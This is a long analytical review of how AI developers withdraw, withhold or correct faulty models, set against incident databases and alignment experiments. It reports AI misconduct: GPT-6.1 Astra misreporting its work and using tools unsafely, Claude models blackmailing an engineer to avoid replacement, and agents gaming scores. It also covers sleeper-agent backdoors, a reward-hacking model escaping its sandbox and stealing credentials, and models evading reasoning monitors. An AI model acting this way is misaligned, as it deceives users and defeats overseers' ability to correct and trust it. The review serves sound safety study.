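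The pause in training set OpenAI back more. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the incident, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks. Delaying a company's next product is better evidence of real doubt than locking away a prototype, though OpenAI's doubts were about its safeguards and research systems as well as its models.

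### GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said the incident had not affected the availability of its products, and its technical report in late August still described GPT-5.6 as commercially available. On 1 September, Forlini called Sol OpenAI's current frontier model.

OpenAI's explanation was that the Sol agents in the test were set up differently from the product. They ran without the public version's system prompt, its automatic review of actions, or the classifiers that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's later experiments gave this explanation some support.

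The explanation is reasonable, but it justifies confidence in the safeguards around Sol, not in Sol's dispositions. With fewer safeguards, Sol had joined an attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was relying on these safeguards to prevent this in public use, much as Microsoft had relied on a cap on turns to keep Bing chat polite.

Unlike the research model, Sol also had paying customers. OpenAI could have locked up the research model and kept Sol for purely commercial reasons, because the research model was mainly to blame, or because only Sol had a version with full safeguards. All three reasons favoured the same decision, so it is weak evidence of which mattered most.

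### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. It reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This restriction resembled a feature suspension, but it took effect before launch. OpenAI told reporters it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". That condition was about as vague as the one Peter Lee set for Tay's return.

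An update, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Nobody outside the company had come to rely on the update, so strictly speaking OpenAI withheld the model rather than withdrew it.

The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two ways. According to details quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

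Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding laziness. If a website rejects a user's card during a train booking, a lazy assistant gives up, while an overeager one finds a colleague's card in a shared folder and pays with that. Training that rewards an assistant for finishing the job can easily encourage overeager behaviour while correcting laziness. The long-running model's persistence had caused similar trouble.

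Pearl saw no sign that OpenAI thought it had built a super-hacker. He concluded that the cancelled model was "a faulty product" and that the company deserved credit for not shipping it. This seems about right as an explanation of the decision, but an ordinary fault can still be dangerous. An agent that misreports its actions is hard to supervise, and people increasingly give agents access to their email and files.

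In *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, experts welcomed the decision but had reservations. Fazl Barez of Oxford University argued that such decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

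Baronchelli's last point makes it hard to judge how strict OpenAI's standard was. If the company had only required GPT-6.1 Astra to be no worse than GPT-6 Astra, it could have cancelled the update while still selling a model with much the same faults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned".

Even so, this was an improvement on the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which OpenAI promised to block launches over faults in behaviour. It kept that promise at least once, with GPT-6.1 Astra.

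### What changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

The cancellation did not cover every GPT-6.1 model. On 26 October, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The report includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse after finding that they were easier to jailbreak.

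Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the main alignment findings. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user might read that a job was finished and not learn that part of it had been impossible.

This looks worryingly similar to the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have thought that better safeguards made up for it. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with the last released Astra, not the cancelled one, so it doesn't show how far the cancelled model's problems had been fixed. It does show that OpenAI was willing to release a model that was less honest than its predecessor in at least one way.

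Mowshowitz was more pessimistic. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He argued that similar scores therefore meant OpenAI was losing ground. This is a fair worry, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. But GPT-6 Astra had also shown signs of recognising tests, and it is hard to say how much this affected either model's scores.

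In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz found that reactions after the launch were mostly negative and that the model often went beyond what users intended. Overstepping was the other fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. One blogger's impressions are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but Sam Altman also conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

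### Stopping a model before release

Withholding a model can do much of what withdrawal does, with less disruption to users. OpenAI's customers had protested when it retired GPT-4o. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, they kept using GPT-6 Astra, and they had a newer model seven weeks later.

A company gives up little by cancelling a model, so a cancellation is poor evidence that it can't repair the model. OpenAI may have thought it could fix GPT-6.1 Astra but preferred to put the work into the next version. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether companies are withholding models more often, because developers have always had unsuccessful versions that they never released, and they don't have to announce them.

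Withholding models is also an incomplete substitute for withdrawing them. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a product, as Microsoft said of Bing chat. And a model can harm outsiders while it is still internal. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part, and the research model that did most of the damage was never going to be a product.

### A withdrawal that Anthropic did not choose

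US export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline from 12 June to 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the government's approach a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order on access to new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

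The suspension shows that a leading developer can switch off its best products for 19 days and bring them back. It is a limited test, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and few businesses can have come to depend on it by then. Withdrawing a model after a year, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-4o, is much harder.

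Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so it is not evidence of how far the company trusted its own corrections. Similarly, a developer that restricts a launch may be acting on the government's doubts rather than its own. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

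## Records of many incidents: has withdrawal become rarer?

Individual cases don't all fit a shift from withdrawal to correction. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn, and Bing chat and Grok were later corrected in place, but Microsoft kept its chatbot Zo online after an embarrassing reply in 2017. In May 2023, three months after Microsoft corrected Bing chat in public, an American charity shut down a chatbot called Tessa almost as soon as people complained about it.

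Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count of faulty AI systems and what their owners did about each one, which would be needed to tell whether withdrawal has become rarer. Several large studies suggest that withdrawal is uncommon, but they combine incidents from many years into a single total.

### Withdrawals in the incident databases

Most of these studies rely on public databases that collect news reports about harm from AI. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in one such database, the AIAAIC repository. Those responsible for the harm made some public statement in 51% of cases. Someone, usually the company, changed the system's design in 112 cases (10.6%) and discontinued a product or feature in 47 (4.4%).

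Design changes were therefore more than twice as common as discontinuation, and the true gap is probably larger because companies don't always disclose design changes. The 47 cases include single features and datasets and leave out short suspensions, so they don't correspond exactly to withdrawals. The language model's labels also matched those of human coders on only 87% of the actions the coders checked, so a count this small could be quite inaccurate.

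In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined what, if anything, had stopped the AI system in 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, dating from 2003 to 2026. Two language models coded the cases independently, and Perez settled their disagreements mostly by rules he had fixed in advance. He then excluded cases in which AI played only a minor part, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (80%). A private organisation, such as the developer, stopped it in 76 (6%), and courts and government agencies stopped it in another 99. In the rest, platforms or the system's own controls cut it off.

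The 972 are not a count of systems that companies kept online and corrected, because many of the incidents involve deepfakes, where there may be no company to respond. Perez also counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez coded this as no stop because the harm was already over. He coded Grok's unprompted replies about South Africa the same way, although xAI reversed the faulty instruction within about a day. These rules suit his question, which is whether anyone can halt a harmful system in time, but the resulting counts don't measure how often companies choose correction over withdrawal.

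Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, classified the responses described in 6,893 news articles. One of their categories, system and feature restrictions, combines withdrawing a whole service with disabling part of it. Because they counted articles rather than incidents, an incident covered in fifty articles could count fifty times as much as one covered in a single article. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) avoids much of this double counting by merging duplicate records into 1,901 separate incidents, but it compares those incidents with companies' risk disclosures and doesn't classify how the companies responded.

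In 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging official statements from developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use). In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents and found that only 48 had any tagged response. The tags covered 163 news reports and documents, of which only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. These included Peter Lee's apology for Microsoft, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and Google's first statement on Gemini's images of people. The other tagged items were mostly comments to journalists or reactions from victims and politicians. Five statements are far too few to show a trend.

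Perez's data could come closer to showing whether withdrawal has become rarer. The database dates its incidents, so he or someone else could plot the 76 private stops by year. Whoever did this would also need to separate withdrawals from rollbacks and suspended features, and recode the later corrections that his rules ignore. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and notes that comparing many incidents requires a common way of classifying and reporting them.

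### Studies of cancelled systems

Other researchers have started with discontinued systems. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Most were for policing, welfare or child protection. Agencies had already deployed 31 of them.

The most common reason for cancellation, in 31 of the 61 cases, was that officials doubted the system was effective. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26, and legal action contributed to 19. Many cases had several causes. These cancellations are often better evidence of lost confidence than the withdrawal of a chatbot after bad publicity, because the officials had concluded that the system didn't work. But Redden and colleagues looked only for cancellations, and governments kept no public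 registers of the systems they used, so we can't tell what share of government systems the 61 represent. The search also ended in 2020, before the release of the products that made correction in place familiar.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted gone. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, some only in part. Johnson and colleagues counted the policing software PredPol as abandoned because some police departments had dropped it, even though dozens of American cities still had contracts.

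They found that a typical campaign begins when someone discovers the system or the harm it does. Critics then gather evidence and publicise it, and the owner responds before deciding whether to repair or abandon the system. Publicity mattered a great deal. Oregon's child welfare agency had worked on a screening tool for four years, but dropped it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Court cases took much longer. It took about three years to end Arkansas's use of an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care.

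Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems on which other work depended. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for care, officials had to rush to train human assessors. This explanation is plausible, but the study's four chatbots, Tay, Galactica, Tessa and Lee Luda, are weak evidence for it because their owners had withdrawn all of them. The sample did not include BlenderBot 3 or Bing chat, which stayed online.

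In a British case from the study, exam boards used an algorithm in 2020 to set students' grades, which decided many university places. Although so much depended on the system, the boards rescinded the grades about a week after publishing them. They could do this because teachers had already assessed the students. Having a fallback may therefore matter more than whether a product stands alone.

### Why old takedowns seem so common

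Journalists favour surprising events, so they are more likely to report that a company closed a chatbot than that it edited a system prompt. People also remember the closure for longer. The AI Incident Database began collecting reports only around 2020, so its editors and contributors had to add Tay and other early cases in retrospect, and they were more likely to add the famous ones. A small fault that a company quietly corrected in 2016 has probably disappeared from the record, while a similar fault today may leave screenshots and a post on the company's blog. These biases make withdrawal look more common in the past than it was.

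The database also omits some withdrawals. Perez points out that a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be recorded. This probably affects recent years more, because developers now stop some models before release.

The growth in the number of products matters at least as much. Suppose companies always withdraw half of their faulty research demos and one in twenty of their faulty commercial products. In a year with eight faulty demos and two faulty products, they withdraw about four of the ten systems. In a later year with ten faulty demos and ninety faulty products, they withdraw nine or ten of the hundred. The withdrawal rate falls from 41% to 9.5%, although no company has changed its policy and the number of withdrawals has more than doubled. This must have happened to some extent after 2022, when chatbots went from experiments to commercial products.

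### Lee Luda, Tessa and Gemma

Lee Luda was a Korean chatbot that people talked to on Facebook Messenger. The start-up Scatter Lab disabled it in 2021, 20 days after launch, because it was producing hate speech about gay and disabled people. Scatter Lab later rebuilt and relaunched the chatbot, which Microsoft never did with Tay. Scatter Lab probably had more reason to do this work because it needed its chatbot more than Microsoft needed Tay.

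The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, launched the chatbot Tessa in February 2022 to teach people how to cope with worries about food and their bodies. Few outsiders paid attention to it until May 2023, when the broadcaster NPR reported that NEDA had fired its helpline staff after they voted to unionise and would direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa told her to count calories and lose weight, advice that can trigger an eating disorder. A vice president of the charity accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, NEDA announced that it would shut Tessa down.

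NEDA withdrew Tessa when it was about to depend on the chatbot more than ever, so convenience can't explain the decision. The charity had bought Tessa from another company and probably couldn't repair it alone. Dieting advice also defeated the purpose of an eating-disorder service, much as invented references defeated the purpose of Galactica. By contrast, a search engine with a rude chatbot can still find web pages.

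In 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, the easiest way to try the model, but left other access open, as Meta had done with Galactica three years earlier. By then Google had been correcting its consumer products in place for more than a year, so it was using both withdrawal and correction in the same period.

### Product type and year

In the table, "time live" is how long the system, function or faulty version had been available when its owner responded.

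| Case | Product type | Time live | What the owner withdrew | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Chatbot posting on Twitter | 16 hours | Whole chatbot | Only by accident |
| Zo (2017) | Chatbot in private messages | Months | Nothing | Stayed online until 2019 |
| Lee Luda (2021) | Chatbot on Messenger | 20 days | Whole chatbot | Yes, rebuilt |
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Research demo | Days | Nothing | Stayed online |
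| Galactica (2022) | Research demo | 2 days | Demo, but not the weights | No |
| ChatGPT (2022) | General chatbot | Fault known at launch | Nothing | Stayed online |
| Bing chat (2023) | Chatbot in a search engine | 10 days | Long conversations | Yes, in stages |
| Tessa (2023) | Charity's health chatbot | 15 months | Whole chatbot | No |
| Gemini's images (2024) | Function of a chatbot | 3 weeks | Images of people | Yes, after about 6 months |
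| WizardLM 2 (2024) | Open-weight model | Hours | Official download | Users uploaded copies |
| AI Overviews (2024) | Search feature | Weeks | Answers to some searches | Feature stayed online |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Update to a chatbot | 3 days | Faulty version | No |
| Grok on South Africa (2025) | Chatbot on X and in an app | About a day | Altered instruction | Stayed online |
| Grok praising Hitler (2025) | Chatbot on X and in an app | 16 hours | Public posts | Yes |
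| GPT-4o (2025–26) | Chatbot model | 451 days as default | Model in ChatGPT | For subscribers, until February 2026 |
| Gemma (2025) | Open-weight model | Unclear | Access through AI Studio | Stayed in the API |
| Grok's images (2026) | Function of a chatbot | Weeks | Some edits of photographs | Many still possible |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Internal research tool | Never public | Staff access | Yes, with new safeguards |
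| Model in the Hugging Face incident (2026) | Internal research model | Never public | All use | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Commercial model | Weeks | Nothing | Stayed on sale |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Commercial models | 3 days | Both, after a government order | Yes, by 1 July |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Update to a commercial model | Never released | Planned release | No, GPT-6.2 replaced it |

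The year of an incident is a poor predictor of whether a company will withdraw the system. Before 2023, companies withdrew Tay, Lee Luda and the Galactica demo, but kept Zo, BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT available. In July 2026, OpenAI responded to a single incident by cutting off access to one model and continuing to sell another.

It is more useful to know what the owner would lose by withdrawing a product and what users could go back to than to know that it is a chatbot, which doesn't help much. Tay and Galactica earned their owners nothing. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it had an older version, and later remove the model altogether because it had newer models. Lee Luda may be the only case in which a company chose to withdraw something central to its business with nothing ready to replace it. But having little to lose doesn't guarantee withdrawal, since Meta could have closed BlenderBot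 3 as easily as Galactica.

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and the effect of product type is hard to separate from that of year because hardly any company made money from a chatbot before ChatGPT. The fairest comparison may be between Tay and Grok in July 2025. Both praised Hitler in public posts on the same social network, and both faults lasted about 16 hours. The companies first responded in nearly the same way: Microsoft took Tay offline, and xAI froze Grok's public account. But xAI later let Grok post again, while Microsoft kept Tay offline for good. This is some evidence of a real change between 2016 and 2025, though Elon Musk's tolerance for controversy might explain the difference just as well.

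## Experiments: do corrections to a model's behaviour last?

Grok's faults returned after xAI announced corrections, but outsiders could not tell how much each correction had changed in the model. Researchers who control a model can find out by giving it a fault on purpose, correcting it, and comparing it with a copy that never had the fault.

The comparison helps to distinguish suppressing a behaviour from removing its cause. Suppose a cooking assistant has learned from bad recipes to oversalt everything. If its developer trains it to use less salt in soup and it still oversalts stew, the training has only suppressed the habit in soup. If it now salts every dish like an assistant that was never trained on the bad recipes, the cause has probably gone. Nobody can test every dish, so an experiment can more easily show that the cause remains than that it has gone.

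### Early findings

Two studies from 2024 gave reason to doubt that safety training changes models deeply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi and colleagues, examined Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 models and found that the training mainly affected the first few words of an answer. The models had learned to open with a refusal more than to avoid harmful content throughout. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when they saw a trigger, and this behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Hubinger's team had designed the fault to stay hidden, so it may have been harder to remove than one that arises by accident.

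Developers can partly fix the first weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with one that trains the model in stages, and measured how strongly each discouraged successive tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, the staged method's total effect was about three times that of the standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average effect was 9.0 on the study's scale with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one, so staged training no longer affected mainly the opening words.

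### Reversing a broad fault with 120 examples

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Training on incorrect advice had the same effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

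To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. Weakening the ten features that had produced the most misbehaviour reduced it in the faulty models. The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples made it more likely to act like a nasty one.

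This would also explain why the fault was so easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the faulty model on secure code, and after about 120 examples, 2% of the number that had caused the fault, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

The model trained on health advice became much less malicious, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the broad fault without fully undoing the narrow habit that started it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal even after longer training. Wang and colleagues also warn that so little training may not correct other faults.

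The explanation seems to apply beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought misbehaviour back almost to its usual rate. But this technique, called steering, changes a model's activity while it runs and not its weights, so a developer who relied on it would have to keep applying it.

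### A fault that the standard questions missed

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried a similar correction with far more data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The corrected model almost never misbehaved on the eight questions normally used to detect emergent misalignment. When asked to answer in a format that resembled the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while GPT-4o without either round of training gave none.

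Only about ten bad answers remained out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 answers to each in each of three training runs), mostly to two of the questions. The correction had worked well by ordinary standards, but it had not returned the model to its original state.

The gap was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when the format resembled code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. That model behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

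A developer who asked only the standard questions would have found nothing wrong with either model. The result matters for real products because bad examples usually slip into training among many good ones.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) had already reported this problem under more realistic conditions, in a model that had learned to cheat during training. Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in chat but left problems in agent tasks. Dubiński and colleagues count this as another case of conditional misalignment.

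### Correcting blackmail in Claude

Anthropic also had to correct models it was selling. In simulated office jobs, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and had hardly covered models that use tools and act on their own.

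Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved properly in scenarios resembling the test. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also gave ethical reasons for behaving properly, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training material that included these reasons, about 85 million tokens, it fell to 1%.

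A less obvious remedy worked as well with only 3 million tokens of examples, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas but never faced one itself. The resulting model also performed better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Presumably it had learned something about why blackmail is wrong, rather than only how to recognise a blackmail test.

Anthropic's released models show the same difference. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score was accurate for the test but overstated how well the model's behaviour had been corrected overall.

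Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak. They saw blackmail differently, as a symptom of a wider fault.

### Ten faults in small models

Corrections might spread more reliably if developers aimed at several different tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and compliance with jailbreaks. They had AI agents search for corrections to open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

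For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

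The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resists flattery on 60% of questions before training and 80% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results of three to five tests, which means multiplying them and then taking a root. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is a third but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on only some of the tests.

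All ten faults became less common. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly persisted in conversations with Petri, a program designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. When the agents targeted only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The agents reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from these attempts.

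The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, and they did so on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and no chance to revise it. The agents' speed is still impressive, although small models are quick to retrain.

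Chen and colleagues also tried correcting a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on the task and used about 2,400 examples to raise the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, while Anthropic's training had to deal with many others.

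### Corrections and later training

Developers rarely stop training a model after correcting its behaviour. They go on to teach it to write better code or work for longer, which could undo the correction. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also leaves this question open, and the experiments that address it have produced conflicting results.

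The more encouraging result comes from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). The study trained some agents for safety, some for helpfulness, and some for safety and then helpfulness. It calculated how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness only)

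Suppose, using invented scores, that a model scores 80 after safety training alone, 40 after helpfulness training alone, and 70 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that the later training had erased the safety gain, and 1 that it had not reduced it. In the experiments, the safety gains largely persisted in every model.

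Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements lasted. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks were also meant to make the model less harmful, so they were more likely to reinforce the correction than to erode it.

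OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and gave the third no such documents. It then trained all three to reason through maths and coding problems.

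The documents still made a difference on multiple-choice questions that resembled them, but they had little lasting effect elsewhere, good or bad. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on documents about good AIs and about bad AIs mostly scored about the same. In agent tasks, there was no significant difference on average between any of the three models.

The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI left out safety training to study the documents alone, which may explain the disagreement. A correction is probably more likely to last if later training continues to reward the corrected behaviour, so developers have to maintain it.

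### A hundredfold reduction without retraining

A developer can also reduce a fault sharply without retraining the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into computer systems while working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that had led to the attack. It ran the model with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the tendency to break into systems "can drop over 100x" with this setup.

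This is a large effect, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind it. A hundredfold drop could be from 20% to 0.2% or from 1% to 0.01%, and the first would leave a rate 20 times higher than the second. The word "can" also suggests that the figure may not be typical. OpenAI did not report how much of the drop came from the prompt and how much from the harness.

The prompt and harness control the model without changing its weights. If someone runs the model without them, its old tendency to break into systems should come back, as it had in OpenAI's own tests, which harmed Hugging Face. A model whose dispositions had changed would break into systems less often under any prompt. This distinction may hardly matter to someone who uses the model only through ChatGPT, where the prompt and harness are always present.

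OpenAI is also trying to change the models themselves. It found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents stuck on a possibly impossible task had kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI is therefore expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This training addresses the cause more directly, but the hundredfold figure does not measure whether it works.

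### When a good score misleads

Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests can miss a serious fault in a model. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and in simulations of recent security incidents it escaped from its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model never made such attacks before this training. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving.

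This model could easily pass an ordinary audit, because its misbehaviour depended on the prospect of a high score, much as that of Dubiński and colleagues' models depended on code or fish. A developer who tried to correct it with more chat training might see excellent results but leave the dangerous behaviour almost unchanged.

Real audits have missed serious faults too. In a review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Separate Anthropic research found frontier models altering records and hiding code changes in simulated jobs, after the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

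New tests help with the faults they cover. OpenAI found that its long-running model behaved more safely in use when it improved on tests based on real incidents. But a developer can write a test for a fault only after seeing it happen or guessing that it might.

Tests are a weaker guide where success is hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe it had aligned a model. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this danger by choosing faults that existing tests could measure, so their success may not extend to subtler faults.

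Developers can therefore expect to correct a fault fairly reliably if they know about it, can measure it, and have reason to think it is narrow. Sycophancy in GPT-4o became easier to correct once OpenAI knew it needed to test for it. A fault that appears only in long agent jobs, or only when a model has a chance to cheat, is much harder to correct, because a low rate of misbehaviour may mean only that the test didn't include the conditions that trigger the fault.

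Measurements inside the model may eventually reveal some of what tests miss. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the training examples bad, the model still scored zero for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was already more active. They knew to watch that feature because they had already studied the fault. It is not yet known whether the same approach can find a fault that nobody has seen before.

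## Documents: what developers and laws say about when to withdraw

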